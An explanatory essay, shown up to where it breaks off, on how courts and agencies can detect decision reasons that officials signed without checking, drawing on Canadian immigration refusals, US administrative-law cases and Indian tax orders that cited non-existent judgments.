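# Detecting unverified automated or drafted reasoning in high-volume administrative decisions

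## What it means for a decision's reasoning to be unverified

Mass adjudication means deciding large numbers of individual cases, such as benefit claims, tax assessments and visa applications, under a common set of rules. An official called an adjudicator decides each case and is legally responsible for the decision, and the person concerned usually receives written reasons. Often these are drafted reasoning, meaning text that the adjudicator did not write but that came from a staff writer, a template, a rule-based program or, more recently, a language model. Reasons are unverified if the adjudicator issues them without having checked them against the law and the case file, even if they turn out to be right. Unverified reasons are hard to detect because a checked decision and an unchecked one can have exactly the same wording.

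In late February 2026 Canada's immigration department refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing who was working as a postdoctoral fellow at McMaster University. The refusal letter said her job duties did not match the Canadian work experience she claimed. But the duties it listed were wiring and assembling control circuits and building robot panels, which Adé had never described in her application, according to a March 2026 Toronto Star report retold in Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian’s permanent residence application* (2026). The letter also carried a disclaimer about generative AI, apparently the first in a Canadian immigration refusal. *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, a post by haroldbasset on the technology site Slashdot, quotes the Star's description of the disclaimer,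 which stated that an officer had verified all the generated content and that nobody had used generative AI to make or recommend the decision.

Adé's lawyer, Luka Vukelic, said he could not comprehend how any human being could have made the decision and asked the department to reconsider, and it reopened the file. *When AI gets it wrong*, the Canadian lawyer Powell's (2026) account of April 2026, ends there and does not report an approval.

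Vukelic assumed that software had "hallucinated", or made up, the duties, which is plausible but not the only possible explanation. The immigration advice site Moving2Canada (2026) reported that the occupation code in the refusal was not the one Adé had applied under, though it acknowledged that it might not have all the facts. If so, the duties could have come from the wrong entry in the occupational classification. They could also have come from another applicant's file. A tired officer can make either mistake without AI. Peoples Gazette reports that the department said a human officer made the decision and generative AI had no role in the decision-making. This does not explain where the control circuits came from.

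The *Question Period Note* (2026) of Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), a ministerial briefing dated 12 February 2026, states that the department does not allow generative AI tools "in support of decision-making on client applications". The same ban was already in IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2024). The disclaimer may not contradict this ban under IRCC's own definitions. The 2026 note also lists "generative AI for creating summaries" among the technologies in use, and IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published the same month as the refusal, classes creating summaries and producing documents as administrative tasks outside the decision-making process. An officer could therefore refuse an applicant based on an AI-generated summary of her duties, and IRCC could still maintain that generative AI had no part in the decision.

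IRCC told Parliament in November 2024 that it used no "external" generative AI tools in support of decisions (openparliament.ca, 2024). That wording does not cover internal tools, and in early 2026 IRCC launched an internal chatbot for writing, summarising and analysis. None of the reports connects that chatbot to Adé's file. But the distinction between preparing a decision and making it protects people only if someone checks the prepared material before it is used in the decision, and the disclaimer is the only public evidence that someone did.

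### Authorship, correctness and verification

Much of the commentary on Adé's letter treated three independent questions as one: who wrote the reasons, whether they are right, and whether anyone checked them.

Suppose a rent subsidy is open to people who earn less than 2,000 dollars a month. An adjudicator receives a draft that refuses Mr Dahl because he earned 2,300 dollars in March. She opens his payslip, confirms the figure, and signs. The draft's reasons are correct and checked. If she had signed without opening the payslip, they would have been correct but unchecked. Mr Dahl would have been no worse off that day, and he wouldn't have learned from an appeal how she worked.

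Now suppose that the payslip covers six weeks, so his monthly income is below the limit. The adjudicator opens it, reads the total, overlooks the dates and signs. She has checked the reasons, but they are still wrong. Finally, suppose that the 2,300 dollars came from another applicant's payslip and that she signed without checking. This last version, the kind that makes the news, is the only one in which the reasons are both wrong and unchecked.

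An agency's error rate therefore does not measure how often its adjudicators check, because an adjudicator can check carefully and still make a mistake, or sign a correct draft without checking it. Some mistakes are so large that a failure to check is the most natural explanation. Adé's robot panels are surely an example, but we are still inferring the failure to check from the size of the error.

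Authorship is a separate matter again, as a Canadian refugee case illustrates. In 2024 the Refugee Protection Division, a tribunal within the Immigration and Refugee Board (IRB), took away a man's refugee status after learning of his conviction in Hungary for harassing a former partner. He said that he had known nothing of it and that the Hungarian police had invented the charges. The tribunal quoted the Federal Court as having said that Canadian courts consistently treat criminal harassment as a serious non-political crime, which was the very point it had to decide. Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*, reports what followed. In *Horvath v. Canada*, on 3 November 2026, Judge Angus Grant found that the quotation existed nowhere in the court's rulings, and he sent the case back. He would have thought little of a forgotten citation to a real judgment,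 or of an accurate paraphrase without one. An invented authority on the pivotal question was another matter. (An authority is a legal source, such as a judgment, statute or rule, on which a decision relies.)

Peter Ivanyi, the man's lawyer, does not think a language model produced the invented quotation, although it looks like the work of one. He told Mach that the tribunal had probably misunderstood the large volume of case law the government put before it, and he blamed carelessness. The IRB says it directs its members not to use AI when they write decisions. Judge Grant found it "completely unclear" how the quotation had come about, but he did not need to know this to see that the decision had no basis. People can therefore write unverified reasons themselves, and reasons drafted by a machine are verified if an adjudicator tests every line against the law and the file.

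### Three checks

Checking can mean several things, and an adjudicator may do one and skip another. Here is an invented refusal, short enough to take apart:

> Ms Lund's claim for a carer's allowance fails. Section 14 of the Carers Act requires 35 hours of care a week. In *Marsh v. Benefits Agency* the court held that overnight supervision does not count. Ms Lund's care diary records 28 hours a week, leaving out the nights.

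An existence check confirms that a cited authority or document is real and can be found. Here it means looking up section 14 and *Marsh* and confirming that the diary exists. A person who knows nothing of the case, or a program with access to a legal database, can do most of this in a few minutes. The source used for the check matters. For parties who appear before it, the IRB's *Practice notice* on artificial intelligence counts legal databases and official government websites as reliable sources, but not any AI-generated summaries found in them.

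A support check confirms that the decision's account of a source is accurate, which requires somebody to read the source. Suppose *Marsh* is real, but the court excluded only nights when the carer slept undisturbed. The citation would then pass the existence check and fail the support check. Support checks take longer and involve some judgement, since a paraphrase can differ slightly from its source without misleading anybody.

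The record check confirms that the facts stated in the decision are in this person's file. If Ms Lund's diary records 38 hours and the decision's figure of 28 came from another claimant's diary, the refusal is unsupported even though it states the law correctly. Ms Lund can do this check because she knows what she wrote, but an outsider who has only the letter cannot.

The tribunal in *Horvath* failed at the existence check, while Adé's letter, as reported, failed at the record check. A reviewer who looked up every legal reference in the letter would have missed the problem.

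All three checks start from what the text contains, so they can miss what it leaves out, and a bad decision can pass all of them. In Global News' *Immigration lawyers say automation is partly driving a massive Federal Court backlog*, Winnipeg lawyer Nalini Reddy described a client whom IRCC refused a visitor visa because her family ties in Canada suggested that she would overstay. The woman does have a Canadian partner, so her file gives the statement about ties some support, but her children, the rest of her family and her friends are all in the Philippines. To catch an omission like this, an adjudicator has to read the file before the draft.

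### Where the drafts come from

Staff writers are the oldest source of unverified reasoning. In disability hearings at the US Social Security Administration, for example, the judge decides the outcome and a decision writer often drafts the reasons. Such a writer knows the result before finding an argument for it, and the typical mistake is a rationale that fits the result but was never the adjudicator's own. It may cite real evidence and law. The adjudicator can at least ask the writer where a sentence came from.

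Templates save officials from composing the same sentence thousands of times, but they typically go wrong by supplying a sentence that does not fit the case or would fit any case. Such wording is called boilerplate, meaning standard text repeated across decisions with little or no reference to the individual. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, Cassandra Fultz of the firm DF Immigration gave the example of refusals whose only reason is that the purpose of travel "is not consistent with a temporary stay". She thought it hardly mattered whether a person or a machine had produced the line. Old decisions can serve as templates too. Andrew Koltun, an Ontario lawyer, told Global News of an Afghan refugee who won in court because an officer had not looked at all the evidence. A second officer then copied the first refusal and repeated its error. Lawyers for refused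 applicants see a biased selection of files, however, and a stock sentence is sometimes true. Canadian courts have already had to deal with refusals that officers prepared with Chinook, a spreadsheet tool. The immigration department says Chinook contains no AI, according to the International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*.

A rule-based program applies fixed instructions of the form "if this, then that". Its mistakes typically come from applying a bad rule exactly as written, not from fatigue or invention. For example, a benefits program that treats any deposit as monthly income will refuse everyone who has just received a year's arrears in one payment, and each refusal will come with a neat calculation. Not all such rules start with a person reading the statute. According to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*,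 officers alone developed the rules for some of its sorting tools, while others also draw on advanced analytics, which look for patterns in data. If the data are past decisions, the rules may repeat the errors in them. IRCC maintains that its tools never refuse an application or recommend refusal, so a faulty rule there would mainly cause undeserved approvals of eligibility or longer waits for an officer.

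Language models make a different kind of mistake by writing specific, fluent statements that are false. A model may cite a judgment that no court gave, as in the Indian tax orders that cited fabricated authorities, or state a fact about the applicant that is nowhere in the file. An invented detail is harder to spot than a vague stock sentence because it looks just like one a conscientious officer would have taken from the file. The same prompt might also produce a refusal letter one time and an acceptance the next, as Zeynab Ziaie, a Toronto immigration lawyer, pointed out in the Peoples Gazette article.

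A single letter can combine all of these. A rule-based program might route a file to an officer, who pastes a model's summary into a template and adds a signature that covers all of it.

### Scale, and why mistakes repeat

IRCC's rule-based automation has assessed more than 7 million applications, according to its strategy document. New Canadian Media reports that automated tools sort hundreds of thousands of applications every year, including those for visitor visas and study permits, before an officer opens the file. Ziaie cites internal figures that suggest officers then spend less than two minutes reviewing each one.

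An officer cannot carefully read a bank statement, an employer's letter and a travel history in two minutes. Allowing more time would be expensive, but not prohibitively so. For a hypothetical caseload of 300,000 files, ten extra minutes per file would take 50,000 hours, or roughly thirty officers working full time for a year.

Courts review only a fraction of agency decisions, and even that strains them. According to Global News, Canada's Federal Court received about 6,400 immigration cases in 2020 and more than 28,000 in 2025. The court has 44 judges. Several lawyers attribute part of the increase to automation and hurried decisions. The minister's office disputes this and points to record numbers of applications and decisions. We can't tell from the totals who is right, since either explanation would lead to more litigation.

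A thousand officers who each write their own reasons mostly make different mistakes, but an error in a shared draft is repeated in every decision that uses it. If an agency issues 200,000 refusals a year and one in twenty contains a standard paragraph that misstates the law, 10,000 people receive the same mistake. If one of them wins an appeal, only that decision is corrected. The other 9,999 stand, and new letters repeat the error unless somebody traces it to the standard paragraph and fixes it there.

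When decisions share the same text or rule, errors are easier to trace. Once someone spots a bad paragraph or rule, the agency can search for every decision that contains it. This is harder with drafts from a language model, because the same weakness can produce a different error in each one. One draft may misstate the applicant's job and another may cite a court judgment that does not exist, so there may be no repeated sentence to search for.

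People disagree about what should count as proof that an adjudicator checked the reasoning in a decision. Some consider the signature enough, because the law already holds the responsible official to account for whatever goes out under it. Others would have the courts test the written reasons and set aside decisions whose reasons do not engage with the evidence or the law. Quality review is a more statistical approach, in which the agency re-examines a sample of its decisions, including those that nobody appealed. Some want the drafting process to record what the adjudicator received, opened and changed before signing. Others would not allow a drafting system to be used on real cases until somebody has measured the mistakes it makes.

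## The view that the responsible official's signature is enough

An adjudicator who signs a decision adopts everything in it, whoever wrote it. Some people think her signature is therefore enough, because the law holds her responsible and anyone who believes she signed without checking the decision has to prove it. IRCC takes roughly this position in its February 2026 briefing, which attributes every refusal to trained officers "who remain accountable for outcomes".

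There is a serious case for treating the responsible official's signature as enough, though it can sound like an evasion after the Adé refusal. An agency that decides hundreds of thousands of cases a year has to divide the work, and someone who reads files and drafts reasons all day may well do it better than the official with the legal power to decide. If the law treated delegated drafting as suspect, it would cast doubt on most of a large agency's decisions, including the good ones.

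The rule also stops officials from passing the blame. If an adjudicator could disown a false sentence because a staff writer or a program had produced it, nobody would be responsible for it, since the writer has no legal power to decide and the program cannot be held accountable. Holding the signer responsible for every word gives her a reason to read the draft before it goes out.

The person affected can contest the reasons for a decision without knowing how they were produced. A court can set aside a refusal because it misstates the law or doesn't fit the file. If the refusal has neither fault, an adjudicator who had checked every line would probably have reached the same result. Asking how the official worked would add a second trial to each case. Four hours of questioning in each of the 28,000 immigration cases that reached Canada's Federal Court in 2025 would have taken 112,000 hours,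 or a full year's work for nearly seventy officers.

### The stockyard cases

American courts worked out much of the doctrine in a long dispute over stockyard fees. A 1921 statute let the Secretary of Agriculture fix the fees of market agencies, the firms that bought and sold animals at stockyards, but only after a "full hearing". In 1933 the Secretary cut the fees at Kansas City. The agencies sued, alleging that he had neither heard nor read any of the evidence and knew the case only from talking to his own staff.

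In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the government had to answer the allegation that the Secretary of Agriculture had not considered the evidence himself, because an order without a proper hearing would be invalid. Chief Justice Hughes wrote, "The one who decides must hear." He meant that the Secretary himself had to consider and appraise the evidence behind his findings. The Secretary did not have to sit through the testimony, since examiners could take the evidence and subordinates could sift and analyse it.

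Hughes also rejected the idea that a court need only ask whether the evidence supports the findings. He reasoned that courts give an official's findings great weight because they assume the official conscientiously drew them from the evidence. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to judge reasons without asking how the official reached them. But the duty came from a statute that required a full hearing, in a proceeding that resembled a trial, which Hughes distinguished from ordinary administration. His ruling does not settle whether an officer processing visa forms owes the same duty.

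The case went back for trial, and the Secretary testified candidly about how he had decided it. The record held about 10,000 pages of testimony and over 1,000 pages of statistics. He had dipped into it now and then to get its drift, read the agencies' briefs and the transcript of the oral argument at home, and held several conferences with his staff. He then signed 180 findings written by the department's Bureau of Animal Industry, which had also presented the government's side of the case. He changed only a few of the rates. When asked whether the order was his own conclusion, he said it represented his "own independent reactions" to the Bureau's findings.

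In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the U.S. Supreme Court set aside the order because, according to the main opinion, the agencies had not seen the Bureau's draft findings until the order arrived and so could not answer them. Hughes assumed that the Secretary had understood the evidence well enough, and wrote that courts should not probe an official's mental processes if he gave the hearing that the law required. Five weeks later, when it refused the government a rehearing, the Court now stressed that the Secretary had not made the necessary findings from his own consideration of the evidence. Both sides of the present argument can therefore draw support from the case.

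The Secretary reopened the matter and issued a new order in 1939 covering 1933 to 1937. The agencies called him to testify again and questioned him at length about how much of the record he had studied and whom he had consulted. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Morgan* (1941), Justice Frankfurter wrote that the Secretary should never have been questioned this way. He argued that questioning a judge like this would destroy judicial responsibility, and that courts owed the administrative process the same respect.

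Justice Roberts dissented, partly because of the written record. Conditions at the stockyards had changed since 1933, yet the new rates were the same as the old ones. The examiner who took the fresh evidence had also kept every cost figure but one, to the fourth decimal place. Roberts thought it plain that the Secretary had not considered the changes. Frankfurter accepted that the Secretary had weighed them and concluded that the old rates were still proper. Roberts could compare the figures without the Secretary's testimony, but the comparison couldn't settle the disagreement, since an official might have left the figures alone whether or not he had weighed the changes.

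Together, the *Morgan* cases impose a duty that is hard to enforce. Where a statute requires a hearing, the official must consider the evidence, but a person who suspects that the official did not will usually be unable to ask him.

### The presumption of regularity

American courts apply a presumption of regularity, assuming that officials followed proper procedures and acted in good faith unless a challenger brings strong evidence to the contrary. *When Government Gets it Right* (2025), from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, defends the presumption as a way to keep small procedural errors from derailing judicial review or paralysing the executive. But the presumption only determines who must bring proof, so a court that applies it because there is no evidence either way has not found that anyone checked the decision.

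The limits of the presumption come from a case about Overton Park in Memphis, where the Secretary of Transportation had approved a six-lane expressway. Federal law forbade building through the park unless there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative, and he had issued no findings on that question. Local residents and conservation groups alleged that he had relied on the Memphis City Council instead of making his own judgment. The government replied with sworn affidavits, prepared for the lawsuit, indicating that he had made the decision.

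In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the presumption to the Secretary's decision but still required a court to review it. It rejected the affidavits as after-the-fact rationalisations and sent the case back for review on the full record before him when he decided. The Court also said that if officials made findings at the time of the decision, a judge may question them only after the challenger makes "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". If they made none, questioning them may be the only way to review the decision, although the judge can first let the agency explain it in writing and then read that explanation critically.

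In 1971 a person had to write the findings, so missing findings were a sign that something might have gone wrong. A template or a language model can now supply findings for every case with almost no effort. Once findings exist, the challenger must make the strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour, but an adjudicator who signs a draft unread because they trust it may be acting in good faith. The Court did not say whether signing unread would count as improper behaviour.

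Some lawyers think that rubber-stamping a model's output would be unlawful at least when an agency makes general rules. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, argue that an agency that does this has abdicated its duty to deliberate and explain. They cite a proposal by the US DOGE Service, a government cost-cutting unit, that gave a person twelve minutes to review each AI-generated deregulation plan. They also cite a federal appeals court's warning that officials who depend on "severely skewed staff summaries" may fail to give public comments the consideration the law requires. Their argument is provisional and does not cover individual decisions. It would probably carry over to cases where the adjudicator has a statutory duty to consider the evidence, but the claimant would still have to show that the rubber-stamping took place.

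American judges have become less willing to presume good faith since January 2025. By 20 November that year, Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025) listed over 60 cases under government misinformation and 68 under arbitrary and capricious conduct. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), on the removal of a Federal Reserve governor, the Supreme Court repeated a line from its 2019 census ruling that judges need not show "a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free". Just Security's *U.S. Supreme Court’s Rejection of the “Presumption of Regularity”* welcomes this as a blow to the presumption, but acknowledges a narrower reading, that the Court only demanded a serious cause for removal. Andrew Mergen, who spent three decades at the Justice Department, instead sees an urgent need to protect the presumption, according to Harvard Gazette's *Voice of DOJ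 experience makes case for ‘deference doctrine’* (2025).

This shift may not do much for a person with a routine benefit refusal. The census case was about pretext, where an official knows why she acted and writes down a different reason. An adjudicator who signs a draft without reading it has no hidden motive for a court to expose. The practical benefit may be access to evidence. Just Security notes that a federal court in Massachusetts relied on the same line in February 2026 to let challengers look for evidence outside the agency's own record.

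### Chinook in the Canadian courts

Canada's case law is closer to mass adjudication because it comes from visa files. IRCC stores applications in a database, the Global Case Management System. Otchengco's *Examining the Role of Chinook in Immigration Decision-Making* recounts that since 2018 officers have also used the spreadsheet tool Chinook for temporary residence applications. Chinook draws its data from that database. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* quotes a judge's description of the steps. In Module 3 the officer sees columns with details such as age and marital status, and can open the application documents alongside. In Module 4 she makes the decision, and can adapt ready-made reasons for refusal to the applicant. An officer might read every document before choosing a reason, or only the columns.

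Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian who wanted to start an elevator and escalator business in Canada, was among the early challengers. An officer at the embassy in Ankara refused him a work permit in March 2022, and Haghshenas argued that the refusal was based on artificial intelligence, namely Chinook. In the Federal Court of Canada's *Haghshenas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), Justice Henry Brown replied that, on the evidence, a visa officer had made the decision, not software. He accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input, which is more than IRCC concedes about Chinook, but he thought this made no difference. In his view, a court should ask whether the decision is reasonable in light of the record, and to ask anything else "would elevate process over substance".

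The refusal in *Haghshenas* suited this principle because somebody had almost certainly read the business plan. The officer had noted that the plan projected profits of over $540,000 in the first year without evidence of any clients, and that it budgeted for an office but not for a warehouse to hold the equipment. But the principle Justice Brown stated is not limited to refusals like that one, and finding that an officer made the decision does not establish what the officer read. Under one precedent he relied on, courts also presume that the officer reviewed all the evidence unless the applicant shows otherwise, and they do not require the officer to mention every document. An applicant therefore cannot prove neglect merely by pointing to a document that the reasons leave out.

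Later judges mostly followed him. In *Raja v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), Justice Ahmed of the Federal Court of Canada rejected a similar complaint because, as the International Bar Association reports, the applicant had no evidence that Chinook had caused the officer to overlook anything important. HR Insider's *Is a Decision Maker’s Use of AI Unfair* lists *Kumar v. Canada* (2024) with *Haghshenas* as another challenge to the tool. Mondaq's *How to Challenge a Legal Decision Made With AI* describes a further ruling in which the court dismissed worries about Chinook as speculation without "clear evidence". The applicant and her family had received largely the same reasons, but they had filed the same documents, and the judge thought different reasons would have been more troubling.

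Applicants did better when they challenged the reasons for a decision rather than the software. In *Safarian v. Canada* (2023), Justice Grammond set aside a refusal that consisted largely of boilerplate, apparently from Chinook. The International Bar Association explains that he did not object to boilerplate itself, but needed to be satisfied that the officer had considered the facts.

In *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024), Justice Battista of the Federal Court of Canada set aside the refusals of a study permit and a related visa because the reasons did not fit the applicants' detailed evidence. But he rejected nearly everything they argued about Chinook. He called their estimate of how little time the officer could have had for the file untested. When they pointed out that her affidavit resembled one from another officer in another case, he replied that the lawyers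 who helped draft it might have chosen the wording. The court thus accepted the officer's sworn account of how she decided, even though lawyers may have partly drafted it for her. That isn't unusual in litigation, but it limits what such an affidavit can prove.

The applicants also wanted the officer's working notes. Justice Battista thought them "only marginally relevant, if relevant at all", since judicial review is about reasons, not thoughts. Under cross-examination, the officer had said that she did not know what Chinook's risk indicators were. These indicators flag features of an application that may need closer checking. The file showed none for these applicants, so her answer did not affect the result, but it suggests that questioning an official can reveal things that her written reasons don't. Justice Battista also warned that systematically deleting material generated by Chinook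 was not best practice and could cause the government trouble in a later case.

In July 2026, *AI and accountability* (Karas, 2026) still described *Haghshenas* as the leading authority. Under that decision, Karas noted, applicants must show how the technology affected their case, but they often cannot get the information they need to do so. He discussed these cases alongside *Hussein v. Canada* (2025), in which a lawyer had filed authorities invented by an AI research tool. The court insisted that a human must verify such output and that lawyers must disclose their use of AI. It did not treat the lawyer's signature as proof of checking, and it did not need to presume anything, because anyone could look up the authorities and find them missing.

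### What a claimant would have to prove

Ms Lund, the carer in the invented refusal above, recorded 38 hours of care a week, and the decision gave her 28. Suppose that she wants to show that nobody checked the figure, and not merely that it is wrong. She would have to establish most of the following:

1. **Someone else wrote the reasons.** Earlier versions of the document or the agency's store of templates could show this. It gets her nowhere by itself, because the *Morgan* cases let staff do preparatory work and *Haghshenas* makes the use of a tool irrelevant.
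2. **The adjudicator never opened the diary.** An access log could show this if the agency keeps one. If it records that she opened the diary for twenty seconds, the agency can reply that twenty seconds was enough to find a weekly total.
3. **She did not learn its contents in some other way.** She may have relied on an assistant's summary. To rule that out, Ms Lund needs the summaries, emails and working notes, which a court may consider irrelevant and the agency may have deleted.
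4. **She did not compare the draft with what she knew.** Edits to the draft would be evidence that she did. The absence of edits proves little, since a good draft needs none. The adjudicator knows the answer, but in an American court the 1941 ruling will usually protect her from the question.
5. **The failure mattered.** American courts take account of whether an error did harm, and Canadian courts ask whether a flaw is central enough to make the decision unreasonable. Here the diary is all the proof she needs.

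A sensible lawyer would start with the diary. If it shows 38 hours and the rules require 35, Ms Lund can win without proving how the adjudicator worked. If it had actually shown 28 hours, proof that nobody opened it would probably not have helped her, and she would have had little reason to look for such proof. Court cases therefore expose unverified reasons mainly when the reasons are also wrong, and even then the judgment may record only the error.

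### Who else can look behind the signature

Critics can fairly object that the doctrine hides the defect at issue. Hughes gave an official's findings weight on the assumption that the official had worked through the evidence. If courts presume that the official did this work and forbid questions about it, no one can challenge the assumption, however little work the official did. The agency also has less reason to keep records, because they could only help the other side.

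Defenders of the signature can answer that these rules bind litigants and courts. Frankfurter's argument was about the respect courts owe agencies, and it gives an agency no reason to avoid examining its own work. An internal auditor or outside inspector with the necessary legal powers can interview an adjudicator, compare drafts with final versions and pull the files of people who never appealed. Administrative Law Matters similarly concludes from *Mehrara* that people who distrust the technology should focus on access-to-information requests and changes to the law, because judicial review is a poor way to find out how officials use it.

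This answer has merit, but it contradicts the claim that the signature is enough. If an auditor still has to find out whether the adjudicator checked, the signature shows only who is responsible. Decisional independence, an adjudicator's legal protection from agency pressure over how to decide a case, makes it risky for auditors to ask why she believed one witness over another, though asking whether she opened the file should be safer. Auditors need the same records that Ms Lund needed, which is why some people want to require agencies to log the drafting process. If an agency has deleted the notes and spreadsheets, an inspector a year later has little evidence beyond an officer's memory of one file among thousands.

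## The view that courts should test the written reasons

Even when a court may not ask an adjudicator how she produced a decision, it can review the written reasons she signed. Many legal systems require officials to give reasons when they decide a person's rights, and a judge can enforce that duty using only the decision and the case file, without the official's testimony or a log kept by the agency.

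In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Chenery* (1943) that a court may uphold an agency's order only on the grounds the agency gave when it made the order. Government lawyers cannot save the decision with a better argument they think of during the lawsuit, so officials have some incentive to get the written reasons right the first time.

Written reasons sometimes show on their own that nobody checked them, as when they cite a judgment that does not exist. The adjudicator either never looked for the judgment, trusted a bad source, or failed to find it and cited it anyway. A citation to a real judgment is much weaker evidence that someone did check, because an unread draft can also contain one.

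### Templates and copied judgments

Courts were reviewing copied reasons long before language models existed. A Social Security judge refused Christine Bjornson's claim for US disability benefits and used a paragraph from the agency's template in the decision. In that paragraph, the judge found her statements about her symptoms not credible to the extent that they conflicted with the "above" assessment of the work she could still do.

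In *Bjornson v. Astrue* (2012), Judge Richard Posner of the federal appeals court in Chicago criticized this paragraph. It referred to the capacity assessment as "above", though the assessment usually came below. More seriously, it implied that the administrative law judge had first settled what the claimant could do and then disbelieved whatever didn't fit, when the judge has to decide how far to believe her about her pain before working out what she can do. It also didn't show which of her statements the judge had rejected. The court sent the case back, though it also found mistakes in how the judge had handled the evidence. Later that year, in *Filus v. Astrue*, the same court treated the same wording as harmless if the judge had explained the conclusion properly elsewhere.

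The Supreme Court of Canada faced a more extreme case in *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Centre* (2013), which concerned a child who suffered brain damage at birth. The trial judge's reasons ran to 368 paragraphs, 321 of them copied from the family's written argument without saying so. The Court disapproved of the copying but did not set the judgment aside on that ground. It presumed that the judge had done his job, and required the hospital's side to show that a reasonable person would conclude he had not put his mind to the issues. The judge had rejected some of the family's claims, which suggested that he had thought about them. The Court then examined the findings one by one. It upheld one doctor's liability and overturned the findings against other staff because those findings were wrong.

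In both countries, judges looked through the rest of the reasons for signs that somebody had thought about the case. That is fair to a person who reads borrowed words, agrees with them and signs. It is harder to be as generous when the reasons cite an invented judgment, because nobody could have read it.

### Invented authorities in Indian tax cases

The Buckeye Trust, a family trust in Bangalore, received partnership interests and company shares worth about 6.7 billion rupees and declared no income. A tax officer accepted the return. A more senior official reopened it because the officer had not asked whether the gift was taxable, and the trust appealed to the Income Tax Appellate Tribunal. The trust argued, among other things, that the tax covered "shares and securities" and that an interest in a partnership was neither.

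The tribunal rejected the appeal on 30 December 2024. Writing for a two-member bench in *Buckeye Trust vs. PCIT-2, Bangalore*, Yadav (2024) held that a partnership interest counted as a share. The point mattered because partnership interests made up over 99 per cent of the gift. He cited three Supreme Court judgments and one from the Madras High Court, but according to Tax Management India, none of the four existed. Both members signed the order, although a paragraph on the facts ended with the drafting note "this para will go at last" and a table explained shares with an example about buying Apple stock.

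They withdrew the order eight days later on their own initiative. The recall, reproduced in *Buckeye Trust v. PCIT*, cites only "certain inadvertent errors", so it is unclear who noticed the citations. Sharma reports in *AI proposes, Tribunal Disposes!* that the citations seemingly came from ChatGPT. The trust then learned that the member who wrote the order intended to hear the case again. In August 2025 the Karnataka High Court temporarily stopped him, in an order reproduced in TaxGuru's *Buckeye Trust Vs Registrar*, and the tribunal's president then moved the case to other members.

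The new bench dismissed the appeal again on 12 February 2026, without the four judgments. Dubey (2026), in *Buckeye Trust vs. PCIT-2, Bangalore*, relied mainly on the narrower ground that the first tax officer had made no enquiries into the gift, and left the trust free to argue later that it owed nothing. Under Indian income tax law, a senior official may treat an assessment as erroneous if the officer made it without the "inquiries or verification which should have been made". Dubey read the notices the officer had sent to the trust, found no question about the gift, and did not need the officer's testimony. But the provision applies only when the omission harms the revenue, so a taxpayer harmed by an unverified assessment has to use the ordinary routes of appeal.

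KMG Wires was such a taxpayer. Taxheal's *HC Quashes Assessment Order for Ignoring Supplier’s Reply and Denying Hearing* (2025) gives the full text of the Bombay High Court's order of 6 October 2025 in its case. The company had declared an income of 31 million rupees, and the National Faceless Assessment Centre, which assesses people without meeting them, raised this to 279 million. About nine tenths of the increase came from loans by the company's directors. The officer cited three decisions to justify how he had calculated this part, and the company's lawyer pointed out that none of them existed. The officer had added the rest because a supplier had supposedly not answered a letter, but the supplier had replied nearly three weeks before the assessment, with about 100 pages of documents.

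The tax department apologised for overlooking the reply and conceded that nobody could find the three decisions. It had already issued an order to correct the references. It still maintained that the increases were right, because its inspectors had visited the supplier's address and found no such business there. The judges refused to consider this and quashed the assessment. They ordered a new notice and a personal hearing, and required the officer to give the company at least seven days' notice of any judgment he meant to rely on. This last requirement is clever because it lets the company, which has the strongest motive to check, confirm that the judgments exist.

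Most of the citations in the next case would have passed an existence check. Marhabba Overseas had raised four procedural objections to a demand under India's goods and services tax (GST), and an official had answered each with a judgment. TaxGuru's *Marhabba Overseas Private Limited Vs Union of India & Ors* sets out what the company's senior advocate, S. N. Soparkar, found when his office looked them up:

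| The company's objection | The official's authority | What the advocate found |
|---|---|---|
| The tax office had not supplied its documents | *Coastal Container Transporters*, Supreme Court | Real, with a wrong reference, but about how to classify a service |
| The tax office had skipped a compulsory preliminary notice | *NKAS Service*, Madras High Court | A judgment of the Jharkhand High Court, which had ruled for the taxpayer |
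| The tax office had restarted the same investigation late | *Flock India*, Supreme Court | Real, but about classification and refunds |
| The company had too little time to respond | *Rajasthan State Chemical Works*, Gujarat High Court | A Supreme Court judgment about the meaning of a manufacturing process |

For the last objection, the official also cited a second Supreme Court judgment, which the advocate did not dispute. The official had also attributed to the Gujarat High Court a judgment it never gave. That court concluded that he seemed to have followed AI-generated citations "without reading the actual judgements". It gave only interim relief in its order, which Taxheal's *Judicial Warning* dates to 20 February 2026 and wrongly describes as a remand. The court also asked the government's lawyer to address the need for general rules on how officials cite case law.

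Those rules came from another case, in which a state tax officer in Surat cancelled the GST registration of a small firm, Faiz Enterprise, in December 2025. Kanoi (2026), in *Gujarat HC Quashes GST Orders Over AI-Cited Non-Existent Judgments*, lists the three judgments the officer cited, each with a precise-looking reference such as "2024 (4) TMI 951". The firm showed that one did not exist and that the other two had different references and did not support his conclusion. By then the officer had refused to restore the registration and an appeal authority had also ruled against the firm, according to Taxo.online's *GST Cancellation Order Based on AI-Generated Non-Existent Case Laws Set Aside* (2026).

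The officer appeared in person on 20 August 2026 and apologised. He was on probation, had used AI to draft the order, and had since attended a training course. According to LiveLaw's *AI-Generated Case Laws In Tax Order* (2026), the state offered to restart the proceedings, and the Gujarat High Court set aside everything from the original notice to the appeal decision. By then the firm had been without its registration for eight months. The court praised the state's fairness and ordered a fresh notice.

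### The Gujarat instructions

Two days before that hearing, a senior official of the Gujarat tax department had sent instructions on the use of AI to all twelve of its divisions. Bar and Bench's *Gujarat High Court flags use of AI-generated case laws in tax orders* gives the fullest account. An officer who uses AI for an order has to do the following:

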